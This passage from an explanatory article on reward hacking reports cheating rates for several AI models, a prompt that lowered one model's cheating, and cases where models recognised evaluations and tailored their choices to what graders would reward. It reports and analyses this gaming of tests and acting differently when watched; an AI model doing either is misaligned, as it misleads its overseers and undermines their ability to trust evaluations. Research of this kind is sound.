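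More varied training helped with the coin and the cheese because the reward was correct, but it doesn't solve this problem. When the grader rewards something the designers didn't intend, an agent that follows the grader earns more reward than one that does what the designers intended. Designers can fix the grader wherever they notice the difference, but then both agents behave alike and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the intended one.

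### Do newer models cheat less?

The latest results look better for some developers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. In December, the security company Gray Swan published an independent comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company tested each model in 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

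These large differences between current models suggest that training on outcomes doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, although the figures don't show what the more successful developers did. Capability doesn't clearly explain the differences, as Rogero found that studies disagreed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Prompts against cheating may also work better than they did with o3. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that one such prompt reduced Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 per cent.

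A low rate of misbehaviour is not reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own results. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It said it might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems. In examples that Højmark and colleagues collected, models faced with a conflict between users and graders recognised it as a test and sided with the users. One model's stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.
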